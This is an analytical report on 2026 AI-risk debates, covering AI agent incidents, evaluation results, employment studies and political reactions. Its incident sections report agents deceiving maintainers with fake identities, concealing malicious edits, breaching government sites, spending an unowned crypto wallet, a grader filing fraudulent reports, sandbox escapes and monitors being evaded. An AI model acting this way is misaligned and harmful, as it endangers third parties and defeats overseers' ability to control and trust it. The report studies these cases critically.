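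These cases are also rare. The first three involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. But in most of those transcripts the model had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone, so the low rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it has an open connection and a difficult hacking task.

### The British test of Mythos 5

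The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, accidentally produced a better estimate. In late July it gave seven models a capture-the-flag challenge, in a total of 122 runs. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none.

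In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people, including some messages with harmful files attached. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

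This is much worse than what Anthropic reported in its September assessment, which found no concealment and no coordination between agents. The assessment covered only Anthropic's own four cases, and the company had put off analysing the British one. Anyone who read only that assessment would have been too reassured about Mythos 5.

UK AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, though some had limited effects. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it on an isolated machine. The institute warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped it otherwise. The misbehavior began on 25 July, but the institute's security team did not notice unusual data leaving the system until 28 July. It then contained the problem within about an hour.

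Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that no solution existed within the rules, and a nearly impossible task probably makes a model more likely to use extreme methods. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The "one in five" figure therefore applies to Mythos 5 without its usual filters on a very hard hacking task, and should not be applied to Claude answering emails in an office.

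All of that was public by the time of the lunch. On 23 October UK AISI published a study of why the model had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the challenge in simulation and questioned the model about what it was doing. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A shorter account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026), reported that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

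Anthropic examined the nine runs separately and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The replays were simulations, and a model that correctly recognises a simulation may be like somebody who robs a bank in a video game, which doesn't show any inclination to rob a real one. But the attack in July was on real people, and the model had bad reasons for treating it as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model writes that it is being tested. That seems right, because otherwise a model could excuse anything by writing that none of it was real.

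### OpenAI's and Meta's disclosures

Meta reported an incident of its own in early August, in which, as Mascellino notes, a model reached beyond its test environment.

On 16 September, two weeks before the lunch, OpenAI published the longest list, with six reports of models that had tried to conceal mistakes, fabricated data or acted without permission, all during training or testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes the company's view that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Anthropic's main competitor therefore shared Amodei's concern.

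By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most dated from May or June and that the company had often discovered them months later. The four most recently disclosed cases all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

In one of those four, which OpenAI rated "critical", an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In a case from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The effects were minor, but the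 case raises doubts about using models to grade other models, because companies rely on automated graders to catch misbehavior they have no time to look for themselves.

The graders may also help to cause the cheating. Yoshua Bengio argued in September that if a grader fails to notice cheating, it rewards it, and training then makes cheating more likely. He thought this might explain the Hugging Face attack. The mechanism is plausible, and it gives reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models get smarter, since a smarter model can also cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

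The case with the largest political effect involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered nonpublic parts of a Medicare statistics service after the site had repeatedly refused it access. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, but Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about the incident until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

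Both judgments are reasonable. The incident involved a statistics site, not a hospital, and nobody lost treatment. But the agent was doing ordinary research and had not been told to hack anything. Anthropic had argued that its own models' behavior was unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case weakens that argument, at least for OpenAI's models.

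Examples from outside the laboratories are much smaller. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day before the lunch, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident of additional safeguards. Reports differ on how final the decision not to release was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026, Associated Press) said the company was delaying the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) said it was abandoning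 the release and would concentrate on making later, more capable models safer.

The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

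This is good evidence for Amodei's warnings because OpenAI gave up an imminent product launch over it, which a company is unlikely to do just for show. It also shows that alignment doesn't automatically improve with each new model.

Huang could also cite this event in support of his position, because OpenAI held back a model it had doubts about, as he advises, without a law requiring it to. But holding back a model does not prevent the damage agents do during testing.

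### Whether newer models behave better

Several tests suggest that they do. For its September assessment, Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The November results look better still. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a *sandbox*, the sealed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The September and November tests measured different things, so the 80%, 30% and 3.1% figures do not form a single trend.

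There are good reasons to be cautious about both. In the September test, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Nobody knows how often they would have done the same to a real target. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may also behave well otherwise, but such tests are poorly suited to showing whether it does.

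Anthropic has also been poor at predicting trouble. Its pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, though it has since added one. Anthropic also found that a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

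The improvement is probably at least partly real. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test excluded from training, which plausibly explains the better numbers. But the 3.1% figure comes from tests the model may have recognised, and the true rate in unfamiliar situations could be much higher.

### Attacks by people

In June, Amodei warned about what people would do with models like Mythos, and the evidence on that is mostly from after the lunch. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled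 campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Amodei was right that cyberattacks would soon become a serious problem. He was less right, or at least has not yet been proved right, about what kind of attacks they would be. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The attackers' use of open models is awkward for Huang's argument that such models make everyone safer, but it does not refute that argument, because the agency did not measure how much the same models had helped defenders.

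Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), citing figures from the security firm VulnCheck, reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, mostly thanks to AI. It also reports that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. On that measure, attackers have not become better at turning flaws into attacks.

Attackers have used a constant share of published flaws, but the total has doubled, so the number they have used has doubled too. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws means about 1,400 that attackers have used, up from perhaps 700 the year before. The number could still rise, since attackers may not yet have tried flaws that researchers published in the fall. However, companies can repair flaws once somebody finds and reports them, and many of these had presumably been in the software for years. The figures support the claim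 that the problem is growing, but not that AI has already overwhelmed the world's defenses.

### How fast AI is improving

When Amodei defended himself in the Roosevelt Room, outsiders could do little to check his claim that AI had been advancing faster since the summer, because the best evidence was inside the laboratories.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research, which is the feedback loop Amodei had described.

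This is the strongest outside support for any of his claims about pace, but it has important limits. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a way to check the result, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. A lot of valuable work is vaguer, and progress on it may be slower. METR also studied only one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgment.

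Anthropic could have an interest in appearing to accelerate, because investors are considering its shares. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which makes simple exaggeration less likely.

"Twice as fast" is also a measurement of recent progress. Progress could continue at that rate, speed up again as better models do more of the research, or slow down when the easier improvements run out. Amodei's forecast of a country of geniuses within a year or two requires progress to continue at that rate or speed up. METR's estimate makes that more plausible than it was in January, but it doesn't establish which of the three will happen.

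### From small incidents to a catastrophe

In Amodei's most alarming recent scenario, a swarm of agents takes over much of the internet. The agents would have to break into systems without permission, work for long periods without help, cooperate, spread, and keep what they had taken when people tried to remove them. The incidents of 2026 include examples of the first two. Anthropic's four cases involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The shared accounts in the British test are a primitive form of cooperation. But Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out of its test environment, and UK AISI saw no attempt to attack its own systems.

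In the British test and Anthropic's four cases, the agents were trying to finish a task that people had set them, so the incidents are weak support for fears of a model with ambitions of its own. They are still worrying, because an agent that will deceive strangers to finish a small task might do far more damage with a large one.

Huang's side can fairly say that people have predicted disaster from AI for years, and that the damage so far has been some stolen data, deleted records and a misused wallet. Human reviewers, ordinary security and the companies' own tests stopped several of the worst attempts. Newer models also seem to misbehave less. If that continues, the summer of 2026 may look like the early days of aviation, when engineers learned from crashes how to build safer planes.

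This comparison is limited because early planes could kill only the people in them or beneath them. The total danger from agents depends on how many are running, how much each can do, and how often one misbehaves. If companies ran thirteen times as many agents, that would cancel out a thirteenfold fall in the rate of misbehavior, and a more capable agent can do more harm in the rare cases when it goes wrong. None of the published tests measures all three factors together.

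Amodei's warning about the swarm covers March to September 2027, so in December 2026 it was too early to call him wrong. His case would be much stronger if agents in ordinary use began keeping control of other people's computers after their operators tried to stop them. If September 2027 passes with many more agents at work and nothing worse than the Medicare breach, Huang will have good reason to call this particular warning overdone.

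## What job figures show about the unemployment warning

In May 2025, Amodei forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear and unemployment would reach 10–20% within one to five years. These figures make the forecast the easiest of his warnings to check. By late 2026, economists in the United States and France had found that young people were struggling to get the jobs AI does best. This effect is much smaller than he forecast, and Statistics Canada found no clear effect from AI.

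### American payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared how employment had changed in each group since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

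Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. In data to July 2025, the gap was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

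The 19% is how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell short of where it would have been if it had grown like their employment in other jobs, not a fall in the number of jobs. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in exposed jobs and 43 were in other jobs. By June 2026, the exposed jobs had fallen to about 51 and the others had risen to about 47, so the total was down by only 2%. If the exposed jobs had grown like the others, there would have been about 63 of them, which is 12 more than there were, and 12 is 19% of 63.

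A gap can open even when no jobs disappear. If the exposed jobs had stayed at 57 while the others grew to 47, the gap would have been 9%, but total employment would have risen to 104.

Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. These figures somewhat overstate growth, because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that AI had not caused widespread job loss. For Amodei's forecast to come true in the example, the 57 exposed jobs would have to fall to 28 or 29.

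### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it contributed comes from records of how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but there was no similar pattern in those where they mostly use it as an aid. These records come from Anthropic, though the 19% figure does not depend on them.

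Google economists blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). This explanation has not held up well, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates also barely changes the result.

Education is a bigger problem. Young people's employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap shrinks to 9 points once the economists allow for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it shrinks to 8 points, which could be chance. Perhaps graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or perhaps AI is good at what people learn in college, in which case allowing for education hides some of AI's effect.

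Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that they found the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappears once remote work is taken into account. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the difference narrowed only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler measured hiring, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the number of people employed, so neither result refutes the other. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can do, which makes the two causes very hard to separate.

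The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces most of that difference to education, health care and public administration. AI probably explains some of the 19%, but its share could easily be less than half.

### France and Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported a similar pattern in France in *Generative AI*, a post the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior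 hiring in office occupations.

These numbers measure hiring, which can fall sharply without making a company smaller. Suppose 20 people leave an office of 100 each year and the manager replaces them all. If the job market gets worse and only 15 leave, the manager hires only 15 replacements. Hiring has fallen by a quarter, but the office still has 100 people. Something like this seems to have happened in France, because fewer contracts were ending too. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

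American firms have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but have not laid more of them off. The drop in hiring is still bad for people leaving university, who have no job to keep. This harm is slow to show up in total employment, and Amodei's critics can miss it if they look only at layoffs.

Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in a study published in late October. Using its labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026, it found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people leave or lose jobs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

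In Canada, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In the jobs AI might most easily take over, the rate fell less, from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main reason young Canadians could not find work, hiring should have fallen more in those jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to US tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth as other possible explanations.

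Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding did fall further, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi thought firms might have hired too many people during the pandemic.

The Canadian age group is much wider than the American one. It includes teenagers with summer jobs and people nearly ten years into a career, so a problem limited to recent graduates could be hard to see in it. The Bank of Canada also found that workers in highly exposed jobs had become more likely to be unemployed since 2019, mainly because those out of work had more trouble finding a new job. But that comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

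The French Treasury concluded in June, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment. Too little time had passed, and companies were still making only modest use of the technology. The French and Canadian studies that followed have not really changed that conclusion.

### What AI can do and how companies use it

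AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than its measured effect on jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

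This strongly supports Amodei's view that AI is quickly learning to do office work, but supports his jobs forecast less strongly. Even the best model fails on most of the projects, and a client who cannot tell which ones it got right has to pay someone to check. A freelance project also has a clear brief and a finished product, while a junior employee spends much of the day finding out what the boss wants, talking to colleagues and handling unplanned tasks.

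The American job figures stop in June 2026 and the Canadian ones in August, so both predate Fable 5.2. They are a fair test of how earlier models affected employment, but they can't show how a model that completes two projects in five will affect it.

Surveys of companies suggest that most are still working out what to use AI for. Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, carried out between late February and early April. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Only 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains, and 38% of firms complained that they lacked uses for it. A company that hasn't yet become more productive has little reason to think it can manage with fewer people.

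In Canada, 35.9% of workers used generative AI in their jobs in the year before March 2026, according to Statistics Canada figures reported in *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026). The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services, which include many of the jobs Amodei is worried about, and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. Almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to *AI on the Horizon* by Signal49, a research organisation. But Signal49 found in its own research that employers were more likely to cut junior roles when they adopted AI.

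Both men can cite companies' expectations about employment. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. But the Banque de France (2026) reported in May that, in a survey covering twelve euro-area countries, manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster growth in their workforce. That fits Huang's argument that AI creates work, though it could also mean that companies that were already growing had the money to spend on AI.

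### What other executives forecast at Davos

Other executives also expected trouble. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI might begin to affect junior jobs and internships that year, though he also expected new, more meaningful jobs to appear. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase worried that AI could move too fast for society, and that governments and companies might have to phase it in to prevent unrest. Alex Karp of the data analysis company Palantir thought it would destroy jobs for humanities graduates but leave plenty of work for people with vocational training. Huang talked about the electricians, plumbers and construction workers who would be needed to build data centers.

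Hassabis has the best record so far, mostly because he claimed the least. If anything, he was late, since the American gap among young workers had already reached 15% by July 2025. Karp and Huang can both point to the growth in young people's employment in less exposed jobs, but the payroll study does not show that data centers contributed to that growth.

### Which figures would settle it

Amodei's five years end in May 2030 or, on the most generous reading, in January 2031. The early end of his range has proved wrong, because far fewer than half of entry-level office jobs had gone by June 2026, thirteen months after the interview, but most of the five years remain.

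Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs shrank by about 3% a year between November 2022 and June 2026. It would have to shrink by about 14% a year from then on to reach half its November 2022 level by May 2030. This test is generous to Amodei because it counts some decline from before he made the forecast.

Neither man has proposed a test, and any cutoffs are partly arbitrary. These seem fair:

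| Measure | Would favor Amodei | Would favor Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed US jobs, compared with November 2022 | About a third lower by mid-2028 and half by May 2030 | Back to its old level by mid-2028 |
| US unemployment | At least 10% by May 2030, with office workers hit hardest | Below about 6% through May 2030, while companies use much more AI |
| Total employment at firms that use AI heavily | Clearly lower than at similar firms | Clearly higher than at similar firms |

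The unemployment rate alone is a poor test of Amodei's warning. It rose above 14% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and an ordinary recession before 2030 could make him look right even if AI didn't cause the job losses. So it also matters whether the losses fall mainly on jobs AI can do.

Both men could be wrong. If the gap for young workers grew to 30% and unemployment stayed at 5%, Amodei's numbers would be badly wrong, but Huang would find it hard to keep calling the fear of replacement nonsense when graduates had spent two years looking for a first job. Amodei's later word, "disrupt", is harder to test. If a job counts as disrupted once a junior employee spends most of the day checking a model's work, he may be right long before 2030 without anyone becoming unemployed.

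## How Anthropic, officials and other executives responded

Hardly anyone responded publicly to the exchange itself, and Anthropic and Nvidia apparently did not comment. Over the next two months, Amodei's critics and supporters mostly discussed his warnings in general, Anthropic's plan to sell shares, or events after 29 September.

| Date | Response | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| After the signing | David Sacks praises the companies for "accepting responsibility" | The accord |
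| 5 October | Senator Bernie Moreno writes to Amodei | The warnings in general and the stock market listing |
| 5 October | Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal write to administration officials | The accord and earlier lobbying |
| 24 October | Lawmakers and officials complain to Axios | The warnings in general and Anthropic's later conduct |
| 27 October | Democrats send Amodei two letters | Anthropic's share prospectus and AI incidents |
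| 25 November | Alexandr Wang and Sam Altman speak up for human control | A later dispute over handing decisions to AI |
| 30 November | Amodei delays training Anthropic's next model | His own call for a slowdown |

### Senator Moreno's letter

Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei five days after the Journal's report. His complaint resembles the one Huang and the other executives reportedly made in private, but nothing connects the letter to the exchange.

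Moreno called Amodei alarmist and gave examples, which Stan lists. He quoted Coxon's remark that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more" than he disagreed. Moreno added that Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

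Coxon's and Hubinger's statements are weak evidence of how Amodei talks, and Coxon no longer worked for him. Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is a better example. That is a very high probability for a disaster, but it is vaguer than Hubinger's estimate, because a dictatorship or lasting mass unemployment might count without anyone dying.

Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that his product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". According to the letter, investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic, about 42 times its revenue.

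Moreno's question has a simple legal answer, which is that a company selling shares to the public has to disclose the risks it considers important. Anthropic could get into serious trouble if Amodei believed in these dangers and the prospectus left them out. The question also raises a more awkward moral one, which is why Amodei builds something he thinks is so dangerous. Anthropic has answered since 2021 that others would build it anyway, and less carefully. Moreno would find it hard to reject that answer, since people who want the United States to stay ahead of China rely on much the same reasoning.

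Moreno also objected that the "panic-inducing commentary" does not tell Americans how AI can defend them against the threats Amodei describes. This is partly fair. Amodei talks about AI's benefits at length, but mostly about medicine and economic growth. Moreno wanted him to say more about national security. He also wrote that dealing with the risks of frontier models does not require a pause or giving up America's lead, 李 reported in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* for Wallstreetcn. It is unclear whether Anthropic replied.

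### The Democrats' letters

On the day Moreno wrote, Warren and Blumenthal raised nearly the opposite concern in a letter to Bessent, Lutnick and other officials. They thought the administration was serving technology executives when it should have been dealing with the dangers of AI. They called the accord another example of industry self-regulation and no substitute for binding rules.

Most of the senators' letter was about a system of compulsory tests that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had drafted in May. The government would have had 60 days to evaluate a frontier model, and only a limited group could have used it for the next 75 days. The government could also have blocked a model whose risks it found unacceptable. The senators cited press reports that executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, after which the tests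 became voluntary and covered fewer models. Zuckerberg and Musk then reportedly took their own concerns to Trump, and a 90-day testing window shrank to 30 days. Trump signed the revised plan as an executive order in June.

The reports are awkward for Amodei because, if they are right, his company helped weaken a compulsory scheme only weeks before he published an essay asking for one. Anthropic may have wanted binding tests but thought this draft was badly designed. Amodei's own proposal had qualified third parties do the testing, whereas the draft had the government do it. But 李's summary of the letter does not give the companies' reasons. The senators asked officials to release by 19 October the drafts, their correspondence with the companies and the companies' answers to a 31-question survey. Those documents would show whether Anthropic had asked for better rules or weaker ones.

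Warren wrote to Amodei on 27 October. She was deeply worried by the risks Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus and wanted answers before the company sold any shares, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Her safety questions included whether Anthropic's controls were keeping up with its models' abilities and how the listing would affect the risks. She also asked about spending commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it.

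Warren and Moreno had both noticed that Anthropic was selling shares in something it called dangerous. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk less about the danger, while Warren wanted him to explain it in more detail. Warren's approach is more useful to investors, who need to know whether the warnings are true.

Also on 27 October, three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to Anthropic and four other companies. They asked for a list by 11 November of all known incidents in which a model had escaped control or got around its safeguards. They also asked to be told of later incidents within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. OpenAI had taken months to discover some of its own incidents, so even full compliance would leave gaps.

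None of these letters was legally binding, and by the end of October neither of the two sent on the 27th was known to have delayed the listing. But the companies had some reason to take them seriously. Three days after the lunch, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, whose committees could then issue subpoenas.

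### "Hiding the ball"

By late October, people in both parties were complaining about how AI executives talk. Curi (2026) drew on named lawmakers and unnamed people close to the White House and Congress for the Axios report *Washington's message to AI execs*. Many of these sources wanted the executives to build their products safely and keep quiet, as the heads of other industries do.

They mainly complained that executives swing between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in one appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell the technology to the public. This is a political objection, since a confusing or unpopular message can still be true. It also assumes that selling AI to the public is the executives' job, an idea Amodei had rejected in his June essay.

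Curi noted a recent poll in which a majority of Americans thought AI was bad for society. That result could be due to Amodei's warnings, as his critics can argue, or to people noticing the risks for themselves, as he can reply.

Executives who sounded relaxed about AI also drew criticism. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, attacked Altman for saying, in Khanna's words, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. The lawmakers' advice to say less therefore applied to these executives as well as to those who gave warnings. Several Democrats saw the industry's unpopularity as a chance to win votes.

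In the article's most damaging claim about Amodei, officials told Axios that he had come to the late September gathering with Trump without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic informed the government of the incidents on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening.

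This matters because Amodei had reportedly told Huang and the others at the same gathering how important it was to be truthful with the public. If he already knew that his company's models had interfered with government sites, he was defending his candor while withholding a relevant fact from his host, but it isn't known how much he knew. Anthropic said it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished reviewing the incidents, and a company that reports too early may get the facts wrong. The nine days between the lunch and the briefing are consistent with either a review in its last stages or a decision to hold back the news to avoid spoiling the lunch.

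Anthropic added that it was working with the administration's new Super Intelligence Force as the force developed a process for reporting incidents. Companies had complained that the existing process was unclear. That is a reasonable defense on deadlines, but Amodei did not need a formal process to mention the incidents to Trump when they dined together two days before the lunch.

Officials asked Amodei to talk less, then accused him of saying too little. They seem to have wanted prompt, private reports of what his models had done and less public speculation about what later ones might do. Amodei had speculated a lot in public but, in this case, had been slow to report. Curi also said Anthropic and OpenAI both habitually published important posts on Friday nights and at weekends. Regulators could not tell whether the companies were trying to bury bad news before their stock market listings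 or were simply inexperienced in dealing with Washington.

Anthropic made things worse with its own AI safety bill. The bill would override state AI laws, a step known as federal preemption that Anthropic had broadly opposed until then. It also defined an AI catastrophe as an incident that caused at least 50 deaths, which drew an angry reaction because it could sound as if Anthropic thought 49 deaths were acceptable. Such thresholds normally decide which events trigger the strictest legal duties, and Politico, cited by Curi, pointed out that landmark state laws in California and elsewhere also use them. The preemption clause is harder to defend. Anthropic's head of public affairs later retreated from parts of the bill, which left officials less sure what the company wanted. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was preparing to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

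### Huang and Nvidia after the lunch

Huang does not seem to have continued the argument with Amodei in public. He instead promoted the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". Stan relays an Axios report that Huang was leading the push for the term and used it repeatedly on a White House panel. He said "AI" once, corrected himself, and said, "I am going to get good at this."

That is an odd cause for someone who had reportedly questioned Amodei's extreme language about what models can do. Amodei predicts that AI will soon be far more capable than people, but he does not call today's chatbots superintelligent. Taken literally, Huang's preferred name is a bigger claim about existing products than any of Amodei's warnings. But the name is cheerful, which suggests that tone was a large part of what bothered Huang.

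In November Huang briefly lost his job, for reasons unrelated to Amodei. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* describes the revelation that he had had an extramarital affair with a woman alleged to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The revelation drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that US investigators had been examining since 2024 on suspicion of routing Nvidia's AI chips to China. On 12 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily.

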